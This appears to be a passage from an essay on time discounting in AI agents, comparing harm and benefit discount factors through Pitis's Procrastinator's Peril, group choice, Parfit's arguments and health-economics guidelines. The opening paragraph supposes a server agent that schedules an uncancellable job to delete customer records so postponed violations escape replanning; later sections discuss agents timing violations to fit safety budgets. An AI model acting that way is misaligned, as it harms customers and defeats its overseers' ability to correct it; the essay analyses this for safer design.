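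An agent that discounts harm steeply has the opposite incentive. At step 0, it values the plan to violate from step 2 onward at 88, but it knows that it will keep putting the plan off. It would therefore give up some value to start a process that commits the violations automatically and that it cannot cancel. The server agent could do this by scheduling a job that deletes customer records and giving up the right to edit the schedule. The postponed violation then becomes a delayed harm that replanning no longer prevents. A designer who relies on replanning to keep such an agent harmless must also make sure that it cannot start such a process.

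Sophisticated behaviour is not always well defined, either. Skalse and Abate prove that a sophisticated policy without randomness exists whenever every run ends after a limited number of steps. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) notes that without such a limit, there may be no such policy, even in a model with finitely many states.

### The Procrastinator's Peril

The conflict between discount factors has nothing to do with harm in particular, since any two objectives with different factors can produce it. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates it with an agent that can either work or play at each step. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5. Work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two discounted totals:

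| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. But at the next step, the agent faces the same table, so it plays again and ends up with the worst of the four plans. Pitis calls this the "Procrastinator's Peril". In the terms used earlier, play is a violation with a gain of 0.5 and a harm of 0.3 from the work left undone. It is worthwhile while (0.5/0.9)^t exceeds 0.6, which is true only at step 0.

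Pitis then proves that no clever way of combining the objectives avoids the problem. He asks for a combined preference that satisfies four axioms, each of which seems reasonable:

- Each objective's ranking of possible futures, and the combined ranking, must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for ranking gambles by expected utility. One of them, independence, means that outcomes that could have happened but didn't have no bearing on the choice.
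- The combined preference must be dynamically consistent. If the agent prefers one continuation to another before it takes an action, it must still prefer it afterwards.
- If every objective is indifferent between two futures, the combined preference must be indifferent too. This is called Pareto indifference.
- The method must work for any set of objectives, including objectives with different discount factors, and every objective must be able to make a difference.

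The conflict takes only a few lines to see. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, expected utility and Pareto indifference together force the combined value to be a weighted sum with fixed weights. Let w_1 and w_2 be the weights of two objectives, γ_1 and γ_2 their discount factors, and V_1 and V_2 the values they give to everything from the next step on:

```
what the future adds to today's total:   w_1·γ_1·V_1 + w_2·γ_2·V_2
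the same future, valued tomorrow:        w_1·V_1 + w_2·V_2
```

Dynamic consistency requires the two lines to rank all possible futures in the same order, which happens only if γ_1 = γ_2. Pitis's proof also covers discount factors that vary with the state and the action.

A designer has to give up or weaken at least one of the axioms. Giving up dynamic consistency brings back the procrastinator. Without Pareto indifference, an agent could prefer one plan to another even though both have the same discounted benefit and the same discounted harm. Pitis notes that philosophers and economists have long debated independence, but an agent without it may let things that never happened influence its choices. The easiest option is to weaken the last axiom and allow only objectives with equal discount factors. Pitis suggests that this would be justified if there were an "objective" time preference that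 every objective ought to share, but leaves open whether there is one.

His own solution gives up an assumption not on the list, that the agent's preferences depend only on the current state. Instead, the weights depend on history, because after every step the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. In the Procrastinator's Peril, the weights after one step are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing again is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works. It has to remember only one extra number for each objective, however long its history is.

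After t steps, the ratio of the benefit weight to the harm weight is (γ_r/γ_c)^t, which is the drifting exchange rate. The remedy thus makes a replanning agent behave like a committed one. When γ_r is 0.9 and γ_c is 0.99, this is an improvement because the agent stops violating after step 2. When the factors are swapped, the remedy makes a harmless agent violate from step 2 onward. The remedy also does nothing about delayed harm, which the agent undervalues when it acts.

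Pitis is uneasy about full consistency because it means the preferences at the first step determine everything that follows. As a compromise, he considers resetting the weights every N steps. With a reset every ten steps, the agent with γ_r = 0.9 violates at three steps in ten, and the agent with γ_r = 0.99 at eight in ten. He also considers a compromise he calls historical discounting, in which the influence of past weights fades gradually.

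### Groups whose members differ in patience

Economists have found the same problem in groups. In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011), Jackson and Yariv describe a couple, Constantine and Patience, who always maximise the sum of their discounted utilities. Constantine's discount factor is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. Offered 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow, they compare 20 with 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 and take the 10 today. If both options are a day later, they compare 13 with 13.35 and prefer to wait for the 15, but when the next day comes, they take the 10 instead.

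Jackson and Yariv prove that if a group's members have different discount factors and the group respects unanimous preferences, it can be time-consistent only by following one member's preferences and ignoring everyone else's. A group that maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities looks more patient the further ahead it plans, because its most patient member's preferences dominate at long delays, just as the slowest discounting does in Feinberg and Shwartz's theorem.

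In a laboratory experiment, they also had people choose on behalf of groups. Three quarters of these people favoured the present as the couple does, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency also requires time invariance, meaning that the group must rank future options the same way at every date. Without this requirement, a group can be consistent and still take all its members into account, as long as each member's weight changes in proportion to that member's discount factor raised to the number of periods since the start, which is the same formula as Pitis's. Millner and Heal also object that the laboratory participants made only one-off choices, so the experiment could not show whether anyone would have abandoned a plan.

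In these terms, a naive replanning agent is time-invariant and a committed agent is time-consistent. Millner and Heal use two examples to ask which property is better. In the first, twins named Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner gives each of them half. Ada is impatient and spends hers. Ten years later, a time-invariant planner would give her some of Bertha's savings, because it considers only the present. Most people would find that unfair, and Millner and Heal conclude that time consistency suits this case better, with the date of the inheritance as the natural starting point. In the second example, successive generations decide how fast to extract a country's oil. Millner and Heal expect time invariance to describe this case better, since each generation applies its own views afresh, but they don't claim that each generation should.

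An agent's start date is a much less natural reference point than an inheritance. Suppose a company runs two committed server agents, one started on Monday and one on Thursday, with hourly steps and discount factors of 0.99 for reward and 0.999 for cost. At the same hour on Friday, one unit of benefit offsets 0.42 units of harm for the Monday agent and 0.80 units for the Thursday agent. The two could disagree about whether to risk an outage, even though it would harm customers equally in either case.

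## Do the reasons for discounting benefits also apply to harms?

Whether a designer should give an agent different discount factors for harms and benefits depends on the reasons for discounting. A later outcome might matter less in itself, the agent might not be around for it, money might earn interest in the meantime, or the outcome might be hard to predict. People usually give these as reasons to put less weight on later benefits. They are harder to apply to a harm to someone else, such as the customers who lose an afternoon's orders because the server agent switched off the clean-up routine.

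### Do later outcomes matter less in themselves?

The argument from pure time preference has one premise, that an outcome counts for less simply because it is later. This premise applies to harms as well as benefits, so anyone who accepts it has a reason to discount both and no obvious reason to use different rates.

Most moral philosophers reject pure time preference. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, quotes Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 called it "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, applies it to deaths from escaped radiation. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one death next year outweighs about 285 million deaths in 400 years. (Parfit puts the figure at over a billion, which is too high for that rate.) He grants that distance in time often goes along with things that matter,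 such as a lower probability, but so does distance in space, and nobody proposes discounting the effects of an act by some percentage per yard.

Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen made the case again in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). In *On Discounting Regulatory Benefits* (2007), Sunstein and Rowell summarise Parfit and Cowen's view that a genetic deformity in twenty years is just as bad as one today, even though a dollar in twenty years is worth less than a dollar today.

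Lloyd disagrees. He imagines someone trapped in a bunker with two missiles who can disarm only one. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other a town of 6,000 people in seventy years. Many people he has asked would disarm the one that fires first. Lloyd defends this answer by arguing that closeness in time, like friendship, strengthens a duty. Mogensen (2019), in *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?*, makes a similar point about family. He cares more about his wife than about other people without thinking they have lower moral status, so caring more about people who are near in time needn't insult those who come later. Lloyd also thinks the weight given to later people has to level off above zero, which avoids Parfit's extreme ratios.

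The person in the bunker is choosing whom to save, whereas the server agent would cause the outage itself. Parfit denies that special concern applies to inflicting grave harms. He argues that a government may put its own citizens first in general, but if its nuclear tests would kill several people, it should not move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that the people killed are foreigners. Mogensen finds this hard to believe as a general rule. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, but the reasons against doing so would be much stronger if the one were your own child.

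Lloyd agrees with Mogensen here, and reports an intuition that goes further. Suppose that killing one stranger today is permissible only if it saves at least five others. Some people think that an act that kills one stranger in fifty years could be permissible if it saved only four others in fifty years. The prohibition on killing would then weaken more over fifty years than the duty to save, and a designer who shared this view would discount harms more steeply than benefits. Lloyd leaves the question open. The intuition comes from informal conversations, so it is weak support for a design choice.

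Even if relations affect the morality of harming, they give the server agent little reason to discount. Mogensen treats partiality as extra concern on top of what everyone is owed, and that extra concern can shrink only to zero. The customers are already strangers to the agent, so it has no extra concern for them to reduce. A constant discount rate of 1.5 per cent a year would eventually reduce concern far below what everyone is owed. Over 500 years, that rate would be acceptable only to someone who valued one of us over 1,710 strangers alive today.

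The people affected are also the same tonight and next week. Greaves points out in *Discounting future health* that partiality toward people who are alive now is no reason to prefer improving their health now to improving it in forty years. She also doubts that partiality belongs in public decisions at all, because the reasons that make it plausible in private life, such as the damage strict impartiality would do to personal relationships, don't apply there. An agent that runs a company's servers seems more like a public official than a parent.

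A person may have a better reason to discount their own future. In *Rationality and Future Discounting*, Ahmed (2018) says the best justification is roughly that less of you will be around to enjoy a later benefit, though he argues that the standard version leaves a person open to exploitation. Frederick and colleagues describe one test of whether people reason this way, which found no relation between how steeply people discounted money and how much they expected to change. This reason concerns a person's own later life, so it cannot justify an AI agent giving less weight to a customer's future loss.

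### The agent may be switched off

A discount factor of 0.99 can represent a 1 per cent chance at each step that the agent stops. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) call this risk the hazard rate in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. This risk is a good reason to discount rewards that the agent must survive to collect, whether or not later outcomes matter less.

Suppose that the server agent has a 1 per cent chance of being shut down at each step, and that three different things could happen at step 200:

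| Outcome at step 200 | Does the agent have to be running? | Expected value tonight |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes a task with a reward of 100 | Yes | 13.4 |
| The agent deletes customer records, a harm of 100 | Yes | −13.4 |
| The disk fills because the agent switched off the routine tonight, a harm of 100 | No | −100 |

An agent that applies a factor of 0.99 to everything accepts the outage for a gain of 20, which is a mistake even by the standards of someone who discounts only for survival. (The table assumes that nobody else notices the problem. If the engineers who shut the agent down would fix it half the time, the expected harm would be 13.4 + 86.6/2 = 56.7.)

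Shutdown can even make a delayed harm more likely. Suppose the agent switches the routine off tonight and plans to switch it back on at step 100, in time to prevent the outage. It has only a 36.6 per cent chance of still running at step 100. If nobody else steps in, the expected harm is 63.4, far more than the 20 it gains. But an agent that treats shutdown as the end of all benefits and harms assigns the plan no harm, because the outage occurs only in runs where the agent has already been shut down.

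A postponed violation should be discounted for the chance that the agent is shut down first, provided that the discount matches the real rate of shutdown. The agent that meets its safety budget by waiting until step 459 to start its violations has a discount factor of 0.99. If that factor is the chance of surviving each step, the company will have shut down about 99 in 100 such agents by step 459. But if the company is satisfied with the agent and leaves it running, the budget is badly wrong.

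Designers rarely know the hazard rate that precisely. Fedus and colleagues explain that an agent unsure of this rate should not discount by a constant factor. If the agent's beliefs about the hazard rate follow an exponential distribution with mean k, its chance of surviving to step t is 1/(1 + kt). With k = 0.01, this is 33 per cent at step 200 and 9 per cent at step 1,000, whereas a constant factor of 0.99 gives 0.004 per cent at step 1,000. So a designer who uses a constant factor when the hazard rate is uncertain gives distant violations much too little weight.

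The shutdown argument supports discounting only outcomes that need a running agent, so it applies to some benefits and not to others. An upgrade that the agent installs tonight may save customers time long after the agent is shut down, and the designer has no reason to discount that benefit for the chance of shutdown either. In standard reinforcement learning, this distinction often coincides with the one between reward and delayed harm, because designers define reward so that it stops when the agent does.

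(A hazard that removes the victims as well, such as extinction, would reduce the expected harm from an outage too.)

### Money can earn interest before the harm occurs

Economists often discount because of opportunity cost. Their reasoning, which Cowen (2007) gives in *Caring about the Distant Future*, is that a dollar invested today yields more than a dollar a year from now, so a project that pays off later must pay more to be worth the same investment. The argument extends to harm through the cost of compensation. If a policy will injure someone in twenty years and $100,000 would make up for it, investing about $37,700 today at 5 per cent would cover the payment. Compensating for an equal injury next year would require investing about $95,200 today.

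Parfit accepts the arithmetic but points out that it applies only if money can make up for the harm, somebody sets the money aside, and the victim receives it. If a policy causes genetic deformities that doctors cannot trace to it, nobody will compensate the children, so it doesn't matter how little the compensation would have cost. An agency that has already built the discount into its rate may not notice that the reason for the discount no longer applies.

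The first premise does not hold for some harms, since no payment can compensate a person for their own death. The second premise often fails in practice. Sunstein and Rowell, who favour discounting, concede that it is "by no means clear" that anyone will invest the resources for later generations.

Sunstein and Rowell nevertheless warn that refusing to discount can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose a regulator values a life at $8 million and spends that sum today to save one life in a hundred years. If the money were instead invested at 3 per cent, it would grow to about $154 million by then, enough to save 19 lives at the same price. They conclude that whether to discount is a separate question from what the present owes to the future. They reply to critics that regulators discount only the money people would pay to reduce a risk, not life or health itself. This is a reasonable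 defence of discounting a budget, but it gives an agent no reason to treat an injury as less bad because it happens later.

Opportunity cost does not justify discounting harms differently from benefits either. Parfit's example is an airport that would destroy beautiful countryside. The pleasure that people would take in the view next year is a benefit, but nobody can reinvest it, so opportunity cost is no reason to count it for more than the same pleasure ten years later. The argument applies to a harm or a benefit only if it can be exchanged for money that someone will actually invest.

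For the server agent, interest is almost irrelevant because the delay is so short. Suppose the company will owe its customers $10,000 after the outage, 200 hours from now. At 5 per cent a year, it can cover the debt by setting aside $9,989 tonight, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.999994 per hour. A factor of 0.99 per hour discounts as much in 200 hours as 5 per cent interest does in about 41 years. Interest is therefore orders of magnitude too small to justify a factor of 0.99, even if the company pays every customer in full.

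### Distant effects are harder to predict

According to the argument from uncertainty, later outcomes should count for less because predictions about them are less likely to be correct. Parfit says this confuses how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. A radiation death predicted for 400 years from now may be less likely to happen, perhaps because someone will have found a remedy by then. That is a reason to assign the death a lower probability, but it would be as bad as any other death if it did happen.

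Applying a discount factor and weighting by probability give the same result only if probabilities fall at a constant rate. Some predictions become more certain over longer periods. The server's disk might be full by step 150, but if nobody intervenes, it will almost certainly be full by step 1,000. A discount factor gives the later prediction less weight even though it is more probable.

Uncertainty about the size of a harm can also raise its expected value. Suppose the agent's best single guess is an outage that costs 100, and that it then considers what else could happen:

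```
someone notices in time           60%  ×     0  =    0
the outage happens as predicted   30%  ×   100  =   30
the backups fail as well          10%  × 1,000  =  100
expected harm                                     130
```

The outage will probably never happen, but the expected harm is still larger than the guess. An agent that handled its uncertainty by discounting at 0.99 would have used 13.4. The same correction applies to benefits, because they can also turn out larger than expected.

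Greaves defends discounting for uncertainty. The benefits of a health programme may depend on a hospital providing follow-up treatment in twenty years, and the hospital may have closed by then. Medicine may also have improved enough that patients would have done well without the programme. An analyst whose model ignores such possibilities will overestimate the benefits, and a discount is a rough way to correct the estimate.

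It is unclear whether the same correction suits harms. Intended benefits often need people to keep cooperating, while a disk can fill up unattended, which suggests a smaller correction for harms. But people look for harms and try to repair them, as in Parfit's example of a remedy for radiation, and they rarely try to undo benefits. Which effect is larger depends on whether anyone is monitoring the disk. An agent can account for this by estimating the probability of each harm, but not by applying a single factor to all harms.

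The correction should also stop once nobody can prevent or reverse the harm. Health economists usually discount each year of life lost to an early death according to when the person would have lived it. At 5 per cent, sixty lost years count as only 19. Greaves objects that hospitals and new treatments can't help someone who has already died, so most of the case for discounting those later years disappears. She makes an exception for the chance of human extinction. If the outage destroys the only copy of the order history, the same reasoning applies to every later month the company has to do without it.

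### How people discount gains and losses

People tend to discount gains more steeply than losses, which economists call the sign effect. In the 1981 study that included the question about a traffic fine, Thaler also asked people how much money in the future would be worth as much to them as $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. The rates for the fine, which people could put off for three months, one year or three years, were much lower.

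Later experiments support the finding. Frederick and colleagues cite six studies as evidence of a preference for taking a loss immediately, and four of these came after Thaler's. They also note that people who show such patterns do not regard them as mistakes.

This could be an argument for copying the sign effect by giving an agent a discount factor closer to 1 for harms than for benefits. The argument is fair when an agent manages its user's own affairs. Someone who would rather pay a fine today than think about it for a year can reasonably expect an assistant to pay it today.

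Thaler's subjects imagined paying their own fines, and dread is one plausible reason to want to get a loss over with. That reason applies less well to harm to third parties. Customers who don't know that an outage is coming don't dread it. If they do know, their dread is a further harm, which the agent should count as occurring when they feel it.

How much people discount their own future money is also a poor guide to how much they discount future effects on others. Lloyd cites one survey in which people with higher discount rates for their own money had lower discount rates for the effects of public policy, and another that found no correlation between the two.

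He also discusses a 2003 survey by Frederick that asked directly about other people's lives. When respondents compared a death from pollution next year with one in a hundred years, 64 per cent called them equally bad. But when they said how many lives a programme would have to save in a hundred years to match one that saves 100 this year, the median answer was 324, a discount rate of about 1.2 per cent a year. This looks like a sign effect for strangers, with no discount on deaths and a modest one on lives saved. However, the first question was about how bad an event is, while the second was about a choice between programmes. Lloyd thinks someone can consistently call two deaths equally bad and still hold that the duty to prevent the earlier one is stronger.

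A designer who wanted to copy human discounting would also have to choose which rate to use. In Thaler's study, the rate for a one-year delay fell from 139 per cent for $15 to 29 per cent for $3,000. The 139 per cent comes from a separate question, in which $15 now was worth $60 in a year. Rates also depend on what people expect. In another experiment in the review, people who expected to receive a video recorder in a year would pay an average of $54 to have it immediately, while those who expected it immediately wanted $126 to wait a year.

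Copying a preference for immediate losses would be even worse, because it requires a discount factor above 1 for harms. With a factor of 1.01 per step, a harm of 14 at step 200 outweighs a harm of 100 now, so the agent would cause the larger harm to prevent the smaller one.

### Harms, benefits and the baseline

Greaves raises a more basic objection to unequal rates. Whether a change counts as a cost or a benefit depends on what one takes as the status quo, so she considers it "all but nonsensical" to treat costs and benefits differently as such. In the server example, suppose the reward factor is 0.99, the cost factor is 0.999, and the clean-up routine is running. Switching it off gains 20 and causes a harm that counts as 81.9, so the agent leaves it on. Now suppose that an engineer has already switched it off. Switching it on costs 20 in lost time and brings the benefit of avoiding an outage,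 which counts as 13.4, so the agent leaves it off. The agent makes opposite choices between the same two futures because the status quo is different.

A defender of unequal factors can answer that the cases do differ, because the agent causes the outage only in the first. The political philosopher Simon Caney holds a view of this kind. As Mogensen describes it, human rights violations keep their full weight however late they occur, although other costs and benefits may be discounted. Mogensen replies that our choices affect who will be born. People in the far future may therefore owe their existence to a policy that seems to harm them, and on some accounts the policy then doesn't harm them. This reply doesn't apply over eight days, because the customers already exist.

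The moral difference between causing a harm and failing to prevent one supports giving more weight to the harms an agent causes, but it does not by itself support discounting them more slowly. If causing an outage is twice as bad as failing to prevent one, that is true whether the outage happens now or in 200 steps. A designer can express this by doubling the penalty for outages the agent causes, whenever they happen, and using the same discount factor for harms and benefits.

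To justify different discount factors, a designer needs a reason to discount the benefits in question that does not apply to the harms. Pure time preference, if anyone accepts it, applies to both, unless the tentative intuition that Lloyd reports is right and harms fade faster. Uncertainty affects both through their probabilities. Interest creates a difference when the benefits are money and nobody will compensate the harms, but over a few days the difference is tiny. Only the chance of shutdown can justify a large gap at the scale of the server agent. A 1 per cent chance per step supports a factor of 0.99 for rewards that end with the agent and for violations that the agent would have to be running to commit, but a factor of 1 for an outage that it has already set in motion.

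## Do economists discount harms to health and nature at a different rate from money?

Most official guidelines discount health at the same rate as money, but a few discount it at a lower rate. Health economists have argued about this for more than forty years, usually over programmes that spend money to save lives. The server agent faces the reverse choice, because it gains working time at its customers' expense. The arguments still apply because, as Greaves points out, the dispute is really about health and money, and either can be a cost or a benefit.

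### The postponement paradox

Much of the case for equal rates comes from two thought experiments, which Attema, Brouwer and Claxton (2018) describe in *Discounting in Economic Evaluations*. Weinstein and Stason argued that two programmes that are identical except for their timing should have the same priority, which requires discounting money and health at the same rate. Keeler and Cretin then showed in 1983 what can happen if health is discounted at a lower rate than money.

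Suppose a programme costs £1 million and saves 10 lives whenever it starts. An analyst discounts the money at 5 per cent a year and the lives not at all:

| Start | Cost in today's terms | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | £1,000,000 | 10 | £100,000 |
| In 10 years | £613,900 | 10 | £61,400 |
| In 20 years | £376,900 | 10 | £37,700 |
| In 100 years | £7,600 | 10 | £760 |

Delaying the programme always looks better, and it will look just as good next year, so the programme never starts. Discounting lives at 1 per cent and costs at 5 per cent only slows the fall in the cost per life, which drops to £67,800 after a ten-year delay. If the analyst discounts both at 5 per cent, the cost per life is £100,000 whenever the programme starts.

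The health economists Gravelle and Smith replied that the paradox is irrelevant to choosing among programmes. A health service usually decides which treatments to fund this year and doesn't consider postponing one for a century. Attema and colleagues add that endless postponement never happened in Britain or the Netherlands while those countries used two rates, though they concede that this doesn't refute the theory. Gravelle and Smith's reply doesn't help with an agent that chooses when to act, such as the server agent, which can check its backups tonight, next week or never.

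Greaves objects that the paradox rests on a wrong estimate of what the saved money would buy. Suppose a treatment costs £10,000 per year of healthy life, and the health service funds anything that costs up to £20,000. In twenty years, a richer health service might fund anything up to £30,000, so it would provide this treatment anyway. The saved money would go to the best treatment still unfunded, at about £30,000 per year of healthy life. Spending £1 million today buys 100 years of healthy life. If the money is instead invested at 5 per cent for twenty years, it grows to £2.65 million, which buys 88 years. The paradox relies on a figure of 265 years, which is what the money would buy at £10,000 per year.

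This reply resolves the paradox for an agent only if someone else would take the precaution later. For example, if engineers will check the backups next month regardless, the agent prevents no extra harm by postponing its own check until then.

Zuber and Fleurbaey (2020), in *To Discount or Not to Discount?*, argue that the cost per life is the wrong thing to compare. The analyst should put a money value on the health gained and subtract the cost. They take a discount rate of 3 per cent for money and 1 per cent for health, and explain the gap by the money value of health, which rises by about 2 per cent a year as people get richer. If the programme's benefit is worth £1.2 million today, its net value depends on the starting year t as follows, in millions of pounds:

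```
net value = 1.2/1.01^t − 1/1.03^t

t = 0:     0.20
t = 10:    0.34
t = 46:    0.50   (the highest)
t = 100:   0.39
t = 200:   0.16
```

Waiting forever is therefore a mistake, but on these figures waiting 46 years is best. Starting at once is best only if the benefit is at least about three times the cost, the ratio of the two discount rates. If the rate for health is zero, no benefit is large enough to justify starting at once, and delaying further is always better. Zuber and Fleurbaey accept this and deny that it is paradoxical, because later health then counts in full while the discounted value of later costs keeps falling. They add that a society that kept postponing its health programmes would become less healthy, so present patients would gain priority and the discount rate for health would rise.

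Their reply works for an agent if the value of preventing harm rises from one calendar year to the next. By year 46, the programme's benefit is worth almost £3 million, so a planner who recalculates then will start it. An agent that merely has two discount factors will not start it, because it restarts the comparison from the present whenever it replans.

Suppose the server agent has a reward factor of 0.99 and a cost factor of 0.999. Checking the backups uses time worth 20 and prevents a harm of 100, whenever the agent does it. Checking now is worth 80, but checking at step 77 is worth 83.4, so the agent waits. At step 77, it faces the same comparison and postpones the check again.

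The example assumes that customers lose nothing while the agent waits. Waiting one step gains the agent only 0.1, so if each step without a check adds more than 0.1 in expected harm, the agent checks at once. For many real precautions, the expected harm from waiting would easily exceed the gain.

### A rising price is equivalent to a lower discount rate

Zuber and Fleurbaey's example uses the relative-price argument, the main case for a lower rate on health. Suppose a year of healthy life is worth v in money today and its value rises at a rate g_v. If the discount rate for money is r, a year of healthy life t years from now is worth

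```
v · (1 + g_v)^t / (1 + r)^t   ≈   v / (1 + r − g_v)^t
```

An analyst can therefore discount the money value at r, or keep the price constant and discount the quantity of health at r − g_v. With v = £50,000, r = 3.5 per cent and g_v = 2 per cent, a year of healthy life thirty years from now is worth:

| Price of health | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.5% | £17,800 |
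| Rising at 2% | 3.5% | £32,300 |
| Constant | 1.5% | £32,000 |
| Rising at 2% | 1.5% | £57,900 |

The second and third rows differ slightly because subtracting the rates is an approximation. The last row counts the rising price twice and makes a future year of health worth more than one today.

People will pay more for a year of healthy life as they get richer, because money becomes less important to them. Many health economists measure benefits in years of healthy life and report a cost per year gained. Because they don't put a price on those years, they may account for the rising price by adjusting the discount rate instead. Weinstein and Stason's argument for equal rates depends on the price staying constant.

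*Discounting and decision making in the economic evaluation of health-care technologies* (Claxton, Paulden and colleagues, 2011) argues that a rising value of health justifies a lower discount rate for both costs and health, but does not by itself justify different rates for the two. If a health service has a fixed budget, paying for one treatment means giving up another, so the cost is also a loss of health. A rise in the value of health therefore applies equally to the treatment's cost and its benefit.

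Attema and colleagues explain that two rates are still justified if the cost of producing health changes over time. Suppose the health service can buy a year of healthy life for £20,000 today and for £22,100 in ten years. Spending £1 million today displaces 50 years of healthy life, but spending it ten years from now displaces only about 45. Later costs therefore matter less and should be discounted at a higher rate than health effects.

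An agent with a fixed number of maintenance hours has a similar choice. If it spends an hour checking backups, it can't spend that hour on security updates, so it is trading one harm for another. A rise in the value of avoiding harm relative to money gives the agent no reason to discount the two harms differently.

How fast the price grows also depends on moral assumptions. In Zuber and Fleurbaey's model, a person's wellbeing is length of life multiplied by the satisfaction from each year's consumption. If society simply adds up wellbeing, an extra year of life is worth more to richer future people, and the discount rate for health is negative. If society gives priority to the worse off, the rate is higher. If that priority is moderate, the rate equals the growth rate of life expectancy, which was about 0.7 per cent a year over the past century. Zuber and Fleurbaey favour a low but positive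 rate, and suggest testing 1 per cent.

Attema and colleagues similarly warn that valuing health more highly over time can give richer generations more weight. A designer who prices harm by what victims would pay to avoid it faces the same problem, because the agent would protect rich customers more than poor ones.

People may also discount their own health less than their own money. In *Discounting health and money* (2018), Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues interviewed 505 people in the Paris region. The participants chose between earlier and later relief from back pain over twenty years, then made similar choices about extra purchasing power. The median discount rates were 2.2 per cent for health and 6.5 per cent for money. Earlier studies gave conflicting results. These choices, like those about traffic fines, also concern people's own lives.

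### Scarce nature

The same argument applies to nature, where the price can rise for an additional reason. Economies can produce more cars and phones, but not more ancient forest. The economists Michael Hoel and Thomas Sterner derived a simple rule for this in 2007. If consumption grows at a rate g_C, the supply of a natural good grows at g_E, and σ measures how easily people substitute one for the other, then

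```
growth of the natural good's relative price = (g_C − g_E) / σ
```

The elasticity of substitution σ is the percentage by which people change their mix of manufactured goods and nature when the relative price of the two changes by 1 per cent. A low σ means that manufactured goods are poor replacements for nature.

Suppose consumption grows at 2 per cent a year, a wetland stays the same size, and the discount rate for money is 3 per cent. The wetland's flood protection and wildlife are worth £1,000 a year today. With a constant price, the services it provides in fifty years would be worth £228 in today's terms. With a rising price, they are worth more:

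| Elasticity σ | Price growth | Equivalent rate for the wetland | Value today of its services in year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2% | £375 |
| 1 | 2% | 1% | £614 |
| 0.5 | 4% | −1% | £1,621 |

(This keeps the rate for money fixed. In Hoel and Sterner's model, scarcity can change that rate too.)

In the last row, losing the services in fifty years is worse than losing them today. If the wetland also shrank by 1 per cent a year, the price would rise by 6 per cent. These results depend heavily on σ, which nobody can observe directly for the distant future. For instance, engineers may learn to replace the flood protection cheaply, but not the wildlife. If the natural good grew faster than the economy, its price would fall and its discount rate should be higher than money's.

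Moritz Drupp and colleagues propose that governments use such a rule to raise the value of ecosystem services over time as incomes grow, and to raise it faster where ecosystems decline. The UK Treasury also prefers adjusting prices. Its *Environmental Discount Rate Review* (2021) rejected a lower discount rate for environmental effects as an imprecise way to account for scarcity and a lack of good substitutes. It recommended better estimates of environmental values instead, and gave the example of new, higher values for greenhouse gas emissions.

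### What official guidelines do

The Green Book is the British Treasury's guide to judging public projects. Its supplement *Discounting* (2026) sets the rate for most effects over the first thirty years at 3.5 per cent a year, but the rate for effects on health and life at 1.5 per cent. The standard rate includes 2 percentage points because people will be richer and get less from extra consumption. The Treasury leaves out these 2 points for health because an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as incomes rise.

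Freeman and Groom (2026), in an independent *Green Book Discount Rate Review* for the Treasury, recommended ending the separate health rate. They proposed a standard rate of 3 per cent for the first thirty years, covering health and the environment with narrow exceptions. Officials would convert each year's health effects into money, using a price that rises over time. If that price rises at 2 per cent a year, the old standard rate of 3.5 per cent gives almost the same result as the health rate of 1.5 per cent. The new standard rate is then equivalent to discounting health at about 1 per cent, so future health effects would count for more than before.

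Reuters reported in September that the Treasury would lower its discount rate (*Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026). According to the University of York (2026), the headline rate drops from 3.5 to 3 per cent, but this doesn't by itself determine whether health keeps its own rate.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service in England, had earlier moved in the opposite direction. It discounted costs at 6 per cent and health at 1.5 per cent until 2004, when it adopted 3.5 per cent for both. During a later review of its methods, NICE said there was an evidence-based case for 1.5 per cent, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*. NICE completed the review in 2022 and kept the existing approach, according to a later answer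 on the same site.

Attema and colleagues found in 2018 that most national guidelines for health economics used equal rates, often without a clear justification. Four used two rates. If a rising price of health is the only reason for the gap, each pair of rates implies a forecast of how fast that price will grow:

| Guideline | Rate for money | Rate for health | Implied growth in the price of health |
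|---|---|---|---|
| UK Treasury, February 2026 | 3.5% | 1.5% | 2% |
| NICE, after the 2022 review | 3.5% | 3.5% | None |
| Netherlands, 2018 | 4% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Belgium, 2018 | 3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Poland, 2018 | 5% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Russia, 2018 | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Canada, 2018 | 1.5% | 1.5% | None |

Attema and colleagues thought 2.5 per cent was quite high for the Netherlands. On the same reading, the Russian figures imply that the value of a year of health doubles about every 14 years, which is even harder to defend. Not every guideline gives the rising value of health as its reason. The Belgian guideline's stated aim is to avoid penalising screening and vaccination too heavily.

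### Modelling the price of harm directly

A designer who gives an agent a lower discount rate for harm may in effect be assuming that the price of harm rises over time, and can check whether it really rises that fast. With hourly steps, a reward factor of 0.99 and a cost factor of 0.999 double the price of harm relative to reward about every 77 hours. At the 2 per cent a year that economists consider plausible for health, the price would rise by less than 0.05 per cent in 200 hours.

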